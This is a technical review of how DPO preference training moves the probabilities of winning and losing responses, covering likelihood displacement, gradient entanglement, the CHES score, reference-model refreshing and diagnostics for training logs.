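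π̃_ref(y | x) = 1 / Σ_k [α_k / π_ref,k(y | x)]

For long responses, the largest term in this sum is much larger than the others, so the combined log-probability is close to the one from the reference model that gives the response the lowest probability. That model may be different for the winner and the loser.

*Intelligently Weighting Multiple Reference Models for Direct Preference Optimization of LLMs* (Wu and Echarghaoui, 2025) compares both methods with ordinary, single-reference DPO. The policy had 0.5 billion parameters, the seven reference models had up to 14 billion, and training used 5,000 pairs. On a safety dataset, single-reference DPO with any of six of the seven references ranked test pairs more accurately than every multi-reference method. On UltraFeedback, only one multi-reference method outperformed single-reference DPO, and only slightly.

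Their suggestion that several references may contribute contradictory gradients does not hold for a single pair, because every reference multiplies the same bracket by a positive number. References can differ only in how much weight they give each pair. The original weighting scheme makes this worse by setting α_k in proportion to the absolute size of reference k's gap, so a confidently wrong reference gets as much influence as an equally confident correct one. In two of the schemes that Wu and Echarghaoui built on the same idea, the most overconfident reference, Phi-3-Medium, received most of the weight, and accuracy suffered.

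The original versions of both methods also produced invalid numbers in the gradient by the fifth batch on UltraFeedback, whose responses are long. Computing 1/π_ref directly for a long response would overflow, but this cannot be the whole explanation, because MDPO never computes that quantity and failed too. Wu and Echarghaoui conclude that one reference model is enough and that it matters little which one is used. The degenerate runs of Liu and colleagues count against the second conclusion, although one study measured the ranking of given responses and the other measured the quality of new ones.

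### Refreshing the reference model during training

*Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2024) presents TR-DPO, a method that updates the reference model during training. A hard update copies the policy into the reference every τ steps. A soft update moves the reference's weights a fraction α of the way towards the policy's after every step.

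A hard update returns D to zero and 1 − a to 0.5 for every pair. At β = 0.1, the weight of a pair with a gap of 30 nats rises from 0.005 to 0.05. By then the loser's tokens have usually become less likely and their residuals longer, so the update strengthens the loser term again where squeezing is strong. It also lets the policy move much further. With free logits and constant residual lengths, reaching a gap of 60 nats takes about nine times as many steps with a fixed reference as with a single hard update at 30 nats.

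Soft updates at the settings Gorbatovski and colleagues favour, α = 0.6 or 0.8, nearly remove the braking effect of the pair weight, 1 − a. If the policy moves steadily, a reference with α = 0.6 trails it by only two thirds of a step. Even if every step widened a pair's gap by one nat, 1 − a would stay above 0.48 at β = 0.1. The weight is then practically constant, as in the unlikelihood baseline that produced degenerate text in the 2023 DPO paper.

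Gorbatovski and colleagues justify refreshing the reference model by the curvature of the loss, which vanishes as a approaches 1. They suspect that when the curvature is this low, training has trouble reversing a decline in the winners' probabilities. But the gradient shrinks with the same factor, 1 − a, so it does little to push the winners down further, and a refresh restores the loser term along with the winner term. The argument therefore gives no reason to expect the winners to recover. Better support comes from a toy decision problem, averaged over 100 runs, in which DPO moved probability to sequences outside the data, while TR-DPO raised the winners' probability and lowered that of the outside sequences.

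Results on language models mostly favour updating the reference model. On Llama-3-8B with supervised fine-tuning, the length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 score rose from 18.2 for DPO to 27.3 with soft updates and 27.7 with hard updates. The DPO score came from the SimPO paper, whose set-up the experiments with updates replicated. When Yuan and colleagues ran both methods themselves, DPO scored 24.3 and TR-DPO 31.8 on the corresponding model. They found gains of 5.8 points on the instruction-tuned Llama but only 2.3 and 1.4 on two Mistral models.

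On the older Pythia models, TR-DPO won more comparisons against DPO than it lost in eight of twelve settings. At 6.9 billion parameters, soft updates lost on both tasks, while hard updates every 512 steps won on both. In the 2.8-billion-parameter model, the benefit of hard updates grew as the interval lengthened from 64 to 512 steps, so it may help to let the gradient weight shrink for a while between updates. TR-DPO's answers also received higher quality ratings than DPO's at equal distance from the starting model. These results are evidence against the claim that strengthening the loser term again is always harmful, but they do not show which term produced the gains.

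Other methods refresh the reference model less often. *Mitigating Visual Hallucinations via Semantic Curriculum Preference Optimization in MLLMs* (2025) resets it between the stages of a curriculum that runs from easy pairs to hard ones. *ATLAS* (2026) replaces it only when the new policy passes a check on a random sample of recent prompts. Every refresh outdates the stored reference log-probabilities, so a program has to recompute them or keep the reference model in memory.

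A refresh also resets the margin in the training log to zero, even though it doesn't change the policy. *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (2026), a study of DPO on one preference objective after another, avoids this in its evaluations by measuring every margin against the original base model, whichever reference the training loss uses.

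## Following both terms into shared parameters

In a language model, the same weights produce the logits of both responses, so a step that lowers the loser's probability also changes the winner's. The direction and size of that change depend on how much the gradients of the two responses overlap. If the loser term acted only on the loser's logits, it would not change the winner's probability, even if it were 100 times as large as the winner term.

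### When the winner cannot fall

Suppose that a model had one logit for every possible response to a prompt, all under a single softmax. Let s again be the learning rate times the pair weight. A DPO step would raise the winner's logit by s, lower the loser's by s and leave the others alone, which changes the log-probabilities as follows:

| Response | Change in log-probability |
|---|---|
| Winner | +s(1 − π_w + π_l) |
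| Loser | −s(1 + π_w − π_l) |
| Any other | −s(π_w − π_l) |

The winner always gains, because π_w is below 1. With the log-probabilities of −250 and −272 from the earlier example, the winner rises and the loser falls by almost exactly s, and nothing else moves noticeably. The conclusion is the same when each token position has separate logits, because the two terms together never push down a winner token's own logit.

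The winner's probability can therefore fall only when several predictions share parameters, and a little sharing may not be enough. The proof by Razin and colleagues mentioned earlier, that the winner cannot fall, covers a one-token answer to one prompt when training changes only the output layer. The winner's gain is still positive in that case because it equals the factor in the table multiplied by |h|², where h is the hidden vector, the fixed features that the output layer turns into logits. The winner can fall once training also changes h, or once the same output layer is used for several positions or prompts.

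### The first-order condition

Let g_w and g_l be the gradients of log π_θ(y_w) and log π_θ(y_l) with respect to all the weights. One step of gradient descent moves the weights by s(g_w − g_l). To first order, each log-probability changes by the inner product of its own gradient with that movement:

change in log π_θ(y_w) = s(|g_w|² − g_w·g_l)

change in log π_θ(y_l) = s(g_w·g_l − |g_l|²)

The winner term contributes |g_w|², which is never negative, so it pushes the winner up. The loser term contributes −g_w·g_l, which pulls the winner down whenever the two gradients point in broadly the same direction. Subtracting the second line from the first shows that the gap D grows by s|g_w − g_l|², so the loss decreases whether the winner rises or falls.

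Take a winner gradient of length 1 and a loser gradient of length 3, with a cosine of 0.5 between them. Their inner product is 1.5. Per unit of s, the winner gains 1 from its own term and loses 1.5 to the loser term, a net change of −0.5. The loser changes by 1.5 − 9 = −7.5. Both responses become less likely while the gap grows by 7. The table varies the loser's gradient and keeps the winner's at length 1:

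| Length of g_l | Cosine | Winner | Loser | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −7.5 | +7 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | +0.25 | −1.5 | +1.75 |
| 1 | 0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 | +1 |
| 3 | 0 | +1 | −9 | +10 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | +0.6 | +0.15 | +0.45 |

The winner becomes less likely when the cosine exceeds |g_w|/|g_l|. A large loser term therefore harms the winner only if the loser's gradient is longer than the winner's and overlaps with it. In the last row, the winner's gradient is the longer one, and the loser becomes more likely.

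The reference model, the pair weight and β enter only through s, so they change how fast the winner's probability falls on a given pair, but not whether it falls.

The condition assumes plain gradient descent, a small step and a single pair. Adam rescales each component of the update, which can change whether the winner's probability rises or falls. In a batch, the other pairs also affect that probability.

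### Gradient entanglement

Yuan and colleagues (Hui Yuan's group, which analysed shared prefixes and suffixes, not Suqin Yuan's) derived this condition and named the coupling gradient entanglement. They also extended it to losses that weight the two gradients differently. If a loss multiplies g_w by d_w and g_l by d_l, the winner rises when

g_w·g_l < (d_w/d_l)|g_w|²

and the loser falls when

g_w·g_l < (d_l/d_w)|g_l|²

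Giving the winner more weight relaxes the first condition and tightens the second by the same factor. DPO weights the two terms equally (d_w = d_l). Yuan and colleagues write that one condition is likely to fail when the two gradients are positively correlated and have similar lengths. For DPO, the correlation must be very high. If the winner's gradient has length 1 and the loser's has length 1.1, the winner's probability falls only when the cosine between them is above 0.91.

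Their token-level analysis shows how even a shared prefix can matter. Suppose two responses differ only in their last token, and training updates only the output layer. Suppose also that the model gives each of M candidates for the last token probability 1/M, and that these include both tokens in the data. The gradients for those two tokens then have squared length |h|²(M − 1)/M and inner product −|h|²/M, where h is the hidden vector at that position. The last token alone therefore adds |h|² to the winner's change and −|h|² to the loser's.

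The update to the output layer also changes the prefix's log-probability, which is part of the winner's. Let A be the gradient of the prefix's log-probability, and b_w and b_l the gradients of the two last tokens. Per unit of s, the complete responses change by

Winner: |h|² + A·(b_w − b_l)

Loser: −|h|² + A·(b_w − b_l)

The prefix adds the same amount to the change in the winner's and loser's log-probabilities. If that amount is below −|h|², the winner's log-probability falls even though its last token has become more likely. This could happen when the loser's last word also occurs several times in the prefix, in similar contexts, because making the word less likely at the end also makes it less likely in the prefix. Yuan and colleagues expect large prefix effects to be more common when the prefix is long.

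In sentiment experiments on GPT-2 small, the cosine between g_w and g_l soon turned negative for one-word answers, and the winning answer's probability rose. When both answers continued with the same words, the cosine was positive and grew with the length of the continuation. The winning answer's probability then fell, and the drop was larger with the longer continuation. For individual tokens, the gradients of "positive" and "negative" had a negative cosine, while the cosine between the gradients of identical words in the two responses was sometimes close to 1.

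All of this fits the account except one result, which Yuan and colleagues report themselves. In the runs where the winner's probability fell, the inner product had not exceeded |g_w|², so the condition predicted a rise. They suggest that the first-order approximation may be too loose. The other pairs in the data may also be responsible. Every pair in the dataset uses the same two sentences, and the winner for a cheerful prompt is the loser for a gloomy one. The condition covers only one pair, so it omits this conflict.

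They also trained Mistral 7B and Llama-3 8B on summarisation. On held-out pairs, the log-probabilities of winner and loser moved up and down together from step to step, and over a whole run both could rise or both could fall. This is weaker evidence for entanglement within a pair than it looks, because training did not use the held-out pairs, and any change in the probability the model assigns to summaries in general would move both log-probabilities at once.

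### How a preference for "No" can raise "Yes"

Razin and colleagues start from the same inner product and ask which parts of the network produce it. They treat every hidden vector h as a parameter that training can change freely, along with the output layer. That layer stores a vector W_i, called an unembedding, for each token i, and the token's logit is W_i·h.

For one-token answers, a DPO step moves h by s(W_w − W_l). With W̄ as the average unembedding, weighted by the tokens' probabilities, the winner's log-probability changes by

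s[(W_w − W̄)·(W_w − W_l) + (1 − π_w + π_l)|h|²]

The first part comes from moving h, and is negative if the movement raises the average token's logit more than the winner's. The second part comes from the output layer and is the positive amount found above.

A small example with invented two-dimensional vectors shows how this can happen. Let h be (0.087, 0.982) and let the model choose among three tokens. Changes are in log-probability, per unit of s:

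| Token | Unembedding | Probability | Through h | Through output layer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No (winner) | (4, 0) | 0.6 | −4 | +0.5 | −3.5 |
| Never (loser) | (6, −2) | 0.1 | −12 | −1.5 | −13.5 |
| Yes | (−4, 0) | 0.3 | +12 | −0.5 | +11.5 |

The vectors for "No" and "Never" point in similar directions, and the one for "Never" extends further. The step makes "No" more likely relative to "Never" by moving h in the direction (−2, 2), which is away from both and towards "Yes". The loss therefore falls, but most of the probability goes to "Yes", the opposite answer.

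OLMo-1B behaved this way in the experiment described earlier, and so did other models. When Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the probability of "Sure" fell from 0.98 to as low as 0.39. The tokens that gained probability included other spellings of "sure", but also "Maybe", "No" and "Never". The winner's probability fell by at least 0.21 in every pairing they report, with the smallest losses in Gemma-2B.

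These runs used one prompt and one-token answers, so likelihood displacement does not require long responses, conflicting examples or a model too small to fit its data, which earlier papers had proposed as causes. It also occurred in models trained without supervised fine-tuning, another proposed cause.

More prompts can still make it worse. For one-token answers, a pair on another prompt, with winner u and loser v, changes the current winner in proportion to the inner product of the two prompts' hidden vectors, multiplied by

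[1 if u is the current winner] − [1 if v is the current winner] + π(v) − π(u)

where both probabilities are those under the current prompt. In the prompts that Razin and colleagues checked, all the inner products were positive. A pair that rejects the current winner therefore usually does harm, as one would expect. But so does a pair with no token in common with the current one, if the model already finds u more likely than v here, because raising u takes probability from everything else.

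### The CHES score

For longer responses, the output layer couples every position of one response with every position of the other. At each position its gradient is the product of the residual and the hidden vector, apart from the sign. Its part of g_w·g_l is therefore a double sum:

Σ_k Σ_k' α_kk' (h_k·h_k'), with α_kk' = (p_k − e_k)·(q_k' − e_k')

Here k runs over the winner's positions and k' over the loser's, and p and q are the corresponding predictions. Each α lies between −2 and 2. Razin and colleagues found that they are mostly positive across several models and datasets, so they set them all to 1. This gives the centred hidden embedding similarity, or CHES:

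CHES = H_w·H_l − |H_w|²

The CHES score is ⟨H_w, H_l⟩ − ‖H_w‖², where H_w and H_l are the sums of the hidden vectors over the winning and losing responses. This is the first-order change in the winner's log-probability with the sign reversed and summed hidden vectors in place of gradients. A higher score predicts a larger fall in the winner's log-probability. For example, if H_w has length 1, H_l has length 3, and the cosine between them is 0.5, the score is 1.5 − 1 = 0.5.

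Computing CHES takes only one forward pass over the data and no gradients, but the score doesn't account for how well the model predicted each token. A token that the model predicted with probability 1 has a residual of zero and contributes nothing to the true gradient, yet it counts fully in the score.

To test the score, Razin and colleagues ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback and took 512 pairs from each of five points in the ranking, from lowest score to highest. They trained a model with DPO on each subset separately and measured the change in the winners' average log-probability. For every model, the results followed the order of the scores. The winners' log-probability rose on the low-scoring subsets and fell sharply on the high-scoring ones. Two other measures of similarity, edit distance and the inner product of the final hidden vectors, did not predict the falls. Results on AlpacaFarm,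 a second preference dataset, were similar.

Length may account for part of this success. For Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, over 99 per cent of the inner products between hidden vectors were positive, so a longer loser adds more positive terms to H_w·H_l. The loser was often longer than the winner in high-scoring pairs and shorter in low-scoring ones. A long loser also tends to have a large gradient, which is already a risk under the first-order condition. Neither of the two rival measures captures a difference in length, so the test does not show how much CHES adds beyond a comparison of token counts.

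The failure of edit distance also qualifies Yuan and colleagues' prediction that responses with more words in common have more strongly overlapping gradients. Whether the winner's probability falls depends on the relative lengths of the two gradients as well as their overlap. Two nearly identical responses have gradients of nearly equal length, so the winner's probability falls only if the cosine between the gradients is close to 1.

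### Refusals that taught compliance

In the safety experiment, DPO on refusals cut the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct by more than half. The experiment used a version of CHES that replaces the sums with averages over tokens, which removes most of the advantage of length. For each unsafe prompt in the SORRY-Bench benchmark, Razin and colleagues sampled two responses from the model itself, and a judge model labelled each as a refusal or not. They preferred refusals to non-refusals and used a reward model to break ties.

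Both models in the study already refused most of the time, so for over 70 per cent of prompts the winner and the loser were both refusals, much like a pair that prefers "No" to "Never". The winning refusals became less likely during training, and Gemma-2B-IT's refusal rate fell from 80.5 to 54.8 per cent on the training prompts, with similar drops on test prompts.

Pairs of two refusals, or of two non-refusals, tended to score higher than pairs with one of each. Training only on refusal pairs, or only on non-refusal pairs, also lowered refusal rates. When Razin and colleagues kept only the lowest-scoring 5 per cent of pairs, the refusal rate rose. It also rose when they kept up to 15 per cent, but fell when they kept more.

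This is better evidence that similarity of content matters than the ranking test is. But it doesn't isolate hidden vectors as the cause, because a filter that dropped pairs whose two responses were of the same type would have removed many of the same examples.

### The kernel factor

Ren and Sutherland describe the coupling in a form that covers any network and any response, including ones outside the training pair. For a step on one example u, the change in the log-probabilities at another example o is approximately

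Δ log π(o) = −η A(o) K(o, u) G(u)

where η is the learning rate. Reading from right to left, G(u) is the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits at u. The kernel K(o, u) turns this into a change in the logits at o. It is the matrix of derivatives of o's logits with respect to the weights, multiplied by the transpose of the same matrix for u. A(o) then applies the softmax, turning changes in logits into changes in log-probability.

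A DPO step has two such contributions, one through the kernel between o and the winner and one through the kernel between o and the loser. If o is the winner itself, the row of A for its token is e − p, the residual with its sign reversed. The loser term's effect on the winner is then

−s Σ_k Σ_k' (p_k − e_k)^T K_kk' (q_k' − e_k') = −s g_w·g_l

which is the harmful part of the first-order condition. The kernel therefore contains all the coupling between responses, and the simpler models in this section are special cases of it:

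| What training can move | Kernel between two positions | Can a single pair lower its own winner? |
|---|---|---|
| Separate logits for each context | Identity in the same context, otherwise zero | No |
| Output layer only | (h·h′) times the identity | Not with one-token answers |
| Output layer and free hidden vectors | As above, plus WWᵀ in the same context | Yes, even with one-token answers |
| All weights | Full product of derivatives | Yes |

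Ren and Sutherland's qualitative arguments assume that the relative influence of one example on others stays fairly stable during training. They checked this directly on a small network for handwritten digits, where the ranking of influences settled after the first epochs. Calculating the full kernel for language models requires too much computation, so they tracked a lower bound on its size, along with the average direction of the changes. Both were fairly steady. The kernel could still change while its lower bound stays steady, so this check is weaker than the first.

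Whether a response gains or loses probability depends on the residuals on either side of the kernel, not on the kernel's size. A strong coupling can therefore help the winner as easily as harm it.

### Squeezing and coupling compared

Squeezing, the flow of probability to the most likely token when training pushes down an unlikely one, takes place within one softmax. Coupling carries the effects of a step from one response to another. The two accounts single out different pairs as harmful:

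| | Squeezing | Coupling |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful losers | Contain tokens that the policy finds very unlikely | Have long gradients that overlap with the winner's |
| Does the winner matter? | No | Yes, the risk depends on the pair |
| Where probability goes | To the top token at each position | To whatever the shared parameters favour, possibly the opposite answer |
| Safer data | Losers sampled from the policy | Winners and losers that differ in content |

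The single-prompt experiments count against squeezing as a complete explanation. "Yes" was already Llama-3-8B's top token when training began, so squeezing alone would have raised its probability further instead of making it collapse.

The refusal experiment supports the same conclusion. Its losers came from the policy itself, which should make squeezing mild, yet the winners' probability fell. When Razin and colleagues instead used human-labelled responses from a range of other models, the winners' probability rose. That comparison is less well controlled, since the pairs in the second set may also have differed more in content.

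Ren and Sutherland summed the log-probability of whichever token the model currently ranked first at each position of the winning response. This total rose from −113 to −63 over eight epochs of DPO, while the log-probabilities of nearly all the complete responses they tracked fell. Coupling alone does not predict this result, because it gives no particular reason for first-ranked tokens to gain so much.

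Their paraphrases show coupling in the same runs. Paraphrases of the loser fell more slowly than the loser itself but faster than paraphrases of the winner, although none of them were used in training. Ren and Sutherland judge coupling too weak to explain why almost everything fell so quickly, and attribute the rest of the decline to squeezing.

The two effects can also work together. Suppose a winner position and a loser position have different tokens but the same prediction p. The coupling coefficient is then α = C − p_w − p_l, where C is the collision probability. Apart from its sign, this is the earlier expression for how the loser term changes another token in its own softmax. Through the output layer, the squeeze at the loser's position therefore also affects similar contexts in the winner. The coefficient is positive whenever the prediction is peaked and both tokens are unlikely, which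 may be why Razin and colleagues found mostly positive coefficients.

In the earlier four-token example, suppose token 2 is the winner's token, the unlikely token 4 is the loser's, and all the hidden vectors have length 1 and the same direction. One loser position then takes away less than half of what the winner's term adds to token 2, but three such positions are enough to make token 2 fall. If the winner's token were the most likely one, each loser position would raise it instead. Squeezing that spreads in this way therefore lowers the winner's probability where its wording departs from what the model would have written. A token that is already the most likely, like "Yes", falls only if the hidden vectors also move.

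The disagreement between the two groups is limited. Razin and colleagues reject squeezing only as a full explanation, so it could still be a contributing cause. Ren and Sutherland write that most of Razin and colleagues' conclusions align with their own. They identify the squeezing effect as the main difference, but say the two analyses "do not contradict each other".

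## Measuring each term in a training run

The loss, the margin and the gradient norm each combine the winner and loser terms, so none of them shows which term is responsible when a run goes wrong. The forward pass already computes most of the values needed to separate the two terms, and the rest can be computed with extra passes on a small sample.

| Quantity | Extra cost | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
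| Δ_w and Δ_l, in total and per token | None | Which response has moved, and how far |
| Pair weight of each pair | None | Which pairs still drive training |
| Squared residual lengths, summed over each response | One pass over logits already in memory | The size of each term in logit space |
| Norms and cosine of g_w and g_l | Up to one extra backward pass and one stored gradient, on a sample | Whether a pair's loser term pulls its own winner down |
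| Log-probability of the top token at each position | Negligible | Squeezing |
| Entropy | Negligible on the training responses, generation time on new ones | Sharpening |
| Log-probabilities of held-out probes | Forward passes | Where the probability goes |

### Reading the log

Batch averages of raw log-probabilities are noisy because each batch has different responses of different lengths. Subtracting the reference model's log-probabilities, which gives Δ_w for the winner and Δ_l for the loser, removes much of that noise and makes trends easier to read. A falling Δ_w shows likelihood displacement but not its cause, since both gradient terms and the updates from all the other pairs affect the winner's log-probability.

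The readings also depend on numerical precision. In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, Ye Yuan (2026) trained Qwen3.5-4B on financial-filing tasks with a length-normalised DPO loss plus a supervised fine-tuning term on the winner. The margin reached about 7 in the training log, where the base model had 4-bit weights, but only about 3 when he measured it with the unquantised base model in 16-bit arithmetic. In the training log, the fall in the loser accounted for over 96 per cent of the margin, while the winner stayed almost level. This doesn't show how much each gradient term contributed, because the winner's level is the net result of its own DPO term, the fine-tuning term and any effect of the loser term. Yuan therefore doesn't attribute the damage he found to either term.

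**The pair weight**, 1 − a, should first be logged as 0.5 for every pair if the policy starts as a copy of the reference model. Any other value suggests a mismatch, such as active dropout. Sasaki and Sato added up 1 − a for each of 1,000 pairs over training, which requires only the margins. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the top tenth of pairs accounted for 12 per cent of the total after one epoch and 52 per cent after three. Late in a long run, a plain batch average therefore mostly reflects pairs that hardly affect the update, so an average weighted by 1 − a is more informative.

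Residual lengths give the size of each term in logit space without a backward pass. At each position, the squared length is 1 − 2p_y + C, where p_y is the probability of the token in the data and C is the collision probability. The sums should start after the first differing token, because the two terms cancel fully before that token and partly at it.

**The gradients with respect to the weights** are the expensive item. If a program runs winner and loser through the model separately, two separate backward passes cost about as much as the usual combined one. If it puts them in one batch, the cost roughly doubles. For an 8-billion-parameter model, one stored gradient in 32-bit precision takes 32 GB, so it makes sense to measure a few dozen pairs every few hundred steps. Three norms are enough to find the inner product:

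g_w·g_l = (|g_w|² + |g_l|² − |g_w − g_l|²)/2

Suppose the gradient norms are 1 for the winner, 1.1 for the loser and 0.4 for their difference. The inner product of the two gradients is then 1.025, which exceeds |g_w|² = 1, so to first order a step on this pair lowers the winner's log-probability. The usual log would show only the 0.4, multiplied by the pair weight, and not that two much larger gradients had nearly cancelled. This test needs gradients for single pairs, because averaging over a batch mixes the conflict within each pair with the conflicts in other pairs.

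Sasaki and Sato report strong cancellation in five models of 124 million to 9 billion parameters. Over 90 per cent of the entries in g_w − g_l were near zero, compared with 4 to 20 per cent for the winner's gradient alone. However, they multiplied the difference by β but not the winner's gradient, so a fixed cut-off would count more of the difference's entries as near zero even without cancellation. The cosine between g_w and g_l measures cancellation more directly.

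With Adam, the inner product may differ in sign from the actual change. Scoring the same pairs again after the update gives the actual change, but not each term's share of it.

**The top token's log-probability and the entropy** are best logged separately on winner text, loser text and new samples from the model. The loser term acts directly on predictions in the loser's contexts, so entropy can fall there well before it falls in those samples.

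**Probes** are fixed responses that the program scores at intervals. Cho and colleagues infer a shift towards other responses whenever the expected changes in the winner's and loser's probabilities add up to less than zero. This is weak evidence for long responses, because a pair with probabilities near 10^−107 has almost no probability to lose, and the movement that matters is among all the other responses. With a softmax, DPO generally changes the probabilities of responses absent from the data. They change a little even when every response has its own free logit, and shared weights add much larger changes. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025) mistakenly states a theorem that these probabilities stay the same, which would make probes pointless.

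A useful set of probes includes a paraphrase of the winner and of the loser, a good answer to a different prompt, and the winner's words in random order as a control. For short answers or refusals, it should also include the opposite answer. The added compute depends on how often the program scores the probes. Ren and Sutherland scored ten responses to each of 500 prompts after every 100 training pairs. That takes 5,000 forward passes, while training on 100 pairs takes about as much compute as 600. Scoring six responses to each of 50 prompts after every 1,000 pairs would add about 5 per cent to the training compute.

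### From symptom to likely cause

| Symptom | What to check | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| The winner's log-probability falls | g_w·g_l against the square of the winner's norm, pair by pair | If larger, the pair's own loser term. If smaller, other pairs or Adam's rescaling |
| Probability moves outside the pair | Top-token log-probability and probes | If top tokens gain and nearly all probes lose, squeezing. If one kind of probe gains, such as the opposite answer, coupling through shared weights |
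| Outputs sharpen | Entropy, Δ_w and the probabilities of loser tokens | If loser tokens are unlikely and Δ_w is falling, the loser term. If Δ_w is rising, possibly the winner term, as in ordinary fine-tuning |
| The gradient norm spikes | Lengths, residuals and weights of the pairs in that batch | A long response or a group of unlikely tokens, on either side. A weight above β means a modified loss or a bug |
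| Evaluation scores fluctuate | Log-probabilities of correct held-out answers, raw outputs, a second seed | If the log-probabilities are steady, noise or the scoring method. If they fall, overtraining, which either term could drive |

Ye Yuan's study gives an example of the last row. Part-way through training, accuracy on a data-extraction task seemed to have fallen to 62 per cent, averaged over eight seeds. Nearly all the answers marked wrong were ones such as "1" where the scorer required "Item 1", and accuracy was 99 per cent once the scorer accepted both. On another task, the loss of accuracy was real. By the end of training, accuracy had fallen by 0.6 points on extraction, 3.5 on tool calls and 30 on routing queries to one of five labels. The log-probability of the correct answers had fallen by 0.15, 1.04 and 1.47 nats per token respectively. Both measures rank the tasks in the same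 order, which makes the log-probability of held-out correct answers a promising probe, although the comparison covers only three tasks.

These measurements only narrow down the cause. Establishing it requires an intervention, such as restarting from a checkpoint shortly before the symptom and weakening one term while keeping the data order the same. With the detached losses given earlier, weakening a term is a one-line change. It also changes how far the model moves, so the original and modified runs should be compared at the same log-ratio gap as well as at the same step.

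### Many kinds of response under DPO

Ren and Sutherland trained Pythia models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters and two small Qwen1.5 models on 5,000 examples from HH-RLHF or UltraFeedback. They probed the models during supervised fine-tuning as well as DPO, which provides a baseline that most studies of DPO lack.

During fine-tuning, the winner's log-probability rose steadily. The log-probabilities of its paraphrases, the loser and unrelated English sentences rose slightly and then fell, although training included none of them. The log-probability of shuffled words fell from the start. A falling log-probability is therefore not evidence of a loser term, because fine-tuning has none. Under DPO, at a similar learning rate, the winner's log-probability fell too, and that of the paraphrases fell much faster than during fine-tuning.

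The total log-probability of the top tokens rose by 50 nats over eight epochs of DPO, as described earlier. The winner gained only 40 nats during fine-tuning, from −130 to −90. This fits squeezing well, but the evidence is correlational because every DPO run had both terms. Ren and Sutherland also found that the decline under DPO was worse after longer fine-tuning. That would follow if fine-tuning makes predictions more peaked, but fine-tuning also changes other things.

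Their intervention was to make the losers likely before DPO began. One model had ordinary fine-tuning on the winners, and the other, which they call "extend", had fine-tuning on both winners and losers. Identical DPO training followed. Two language models then judged the extended model's answers against those of the ordinary one:

| Epochs of DPO | Win rate, ChatGPT as judge | Win rate, Claude 3 as judge |
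|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.3% | 46.8% |
| 2 | 65.2% | 51.5% |
| 4 | 69.3% | 60.5% |
| 6 | 66.7% | 54.3% |

The extended model was slightly worse than the ordinary model before DPO and better after it. When DPO started, the log-probability of the top tokens dropped sharply in the extended model but rose in the ordinary one. The four-token examples predict this difference, because the loser term lowers the top token's probability when that token is the loser. The log-probabilities of the other responses also fell more slowly in the extended model.

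The experiment shows that the extra fine-tuning caused the better result after DPO. It is weaker evidence that milder squeezing was the reason. The extended model had seen twice as many responses, many of the losers were reasonable answers, and its reference model was different too. (The starting pair weights were not, since D is zero for both.)

### The GPT-2 record

Sasaki and Sato continued their GPT-2 Medium run on the same 100 pairs for 1,000 epochs, far longer than any practical run:

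| After epoch | Winner | Loser | Winner minus loser |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −247.2 | −258.9 | 11.7 |
| 100 | −280.5 | −334.5 | 54.0 |
| 1,000 | −308.3 | −436.9 | 128.6 |

The winner's log-probability fell by 61 nats and the loser's by 178. For each nat the loser fell, the winner fell by 0.44 nats up to epoch 100 and by 0.27 after that. The gap between them grew by 0.43 nats per epoch up to epoch 100 and by 0.08 afterwards, as expected from a shrinking pair weight.

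A log like this shows that displacement occurred and that the loss kept improving throughout. Because it includes no run with a term removed and no probes, it cannot show whether each pair's own loser pulled its winner down or whether the other 99 pairs did. It also does not show where the probability went.

### On-policy and off-policy pairs

Yan and colleagues began with a toy model, a three-layer network that maps each of four prompts to a distribution over ten responses. Four responses serve as winners, four as losers, and two never appear in the preference data. In the main run, winners and losers each started with a probability of 0.12. The winners' probability rose and then fell, while that of the unseen responses increased. To simulate off-policy data, the researchers started winners, losers or both at 0.02 instead. Of the four combinations, the best had both at 0.12, and the probability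 of the correct response peaked at about 0.6.

The toy model reproduces the sequence of events, but its four prompts share weights, so coupling between prompts can explain the winners' decline. It has only two unseen responses, too few to distinguish squeezing from random dispersal. The gradients that Yan and colleagues plot beside these curves are derivatives with respect to probability, which do not measure the size of an update.

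The larger experiment ran one epoch of DPO at β = 0.1 on 5,826 pairs of solutions to mathematics problems. For on-policy pairs, Baichuan2-33B wrote eight solutions per problem and GPT-4 picked the best and the worst. The off-policy winners were textbook solutions, and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote the off-policy losers. The scores below are the percentage of answers to 3,072 test problems from two sets that GPT-4 gave full marks. The other columns show changes in log-probability, in nats per token.

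| Winner / loser | 13B score | 13B winner | 13B loser | 33B score | 33B winner | 33B loser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 20.1 | – | – | 44.5 | – | – |
| Baichuan / Baichuan | 23.6 | −0.050 | −0.059 | 47.5 | −0.003 | −0.004 |
| Textbook / Baichuan | 19.8 | +0.051 | −0.306 | 44.2 | +0.158 | −0.073 |
| Baichuan / Qwen | 17.2 | +0.068 | −0.174 | 44.5 | +0.002 | −0.313 |
| Textbook / Qwen | 15.9 | +0.085 | −0.116 | 46.6 | +0.057 | −0.078 |

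(The published averages for the 13B model, 37.1 for the best case and 26.8 for the worst, weight each test set by the size of the other one. The table corrects this, and the ranking stays the same.)

Fully on-policy pairs gave the best results for both models. Their lead over fully off-policy pairs was 7.7 points for the 13B model and 0.9 for the 33B model, the latter about the size of the sampling error on a single score. On the looser measure, which requires only a correct answer, fully off-policy pairs did slightly better for the 33B model on the harder test set, scoring 38.1 per cent against 37.5 per cent.

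The large effect is in the 13B model, for which no pair was on-policy. Yan and colleagues reused the 33B model's solutions to train it because they considered the two models' output distributions nearly the same, and they cite the log-probabilities as confirmation. But the winning solutions had an average log-probability of −0.36 nats per token under the 33B model and −0.92 under the 13B model. The 13B result is better described as the benefit of learning from a stronger related model.

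In both models, the winner's log-probability fell in the best case and rose in all the others. A small fall is therefore not a reliable sign of a bad run.

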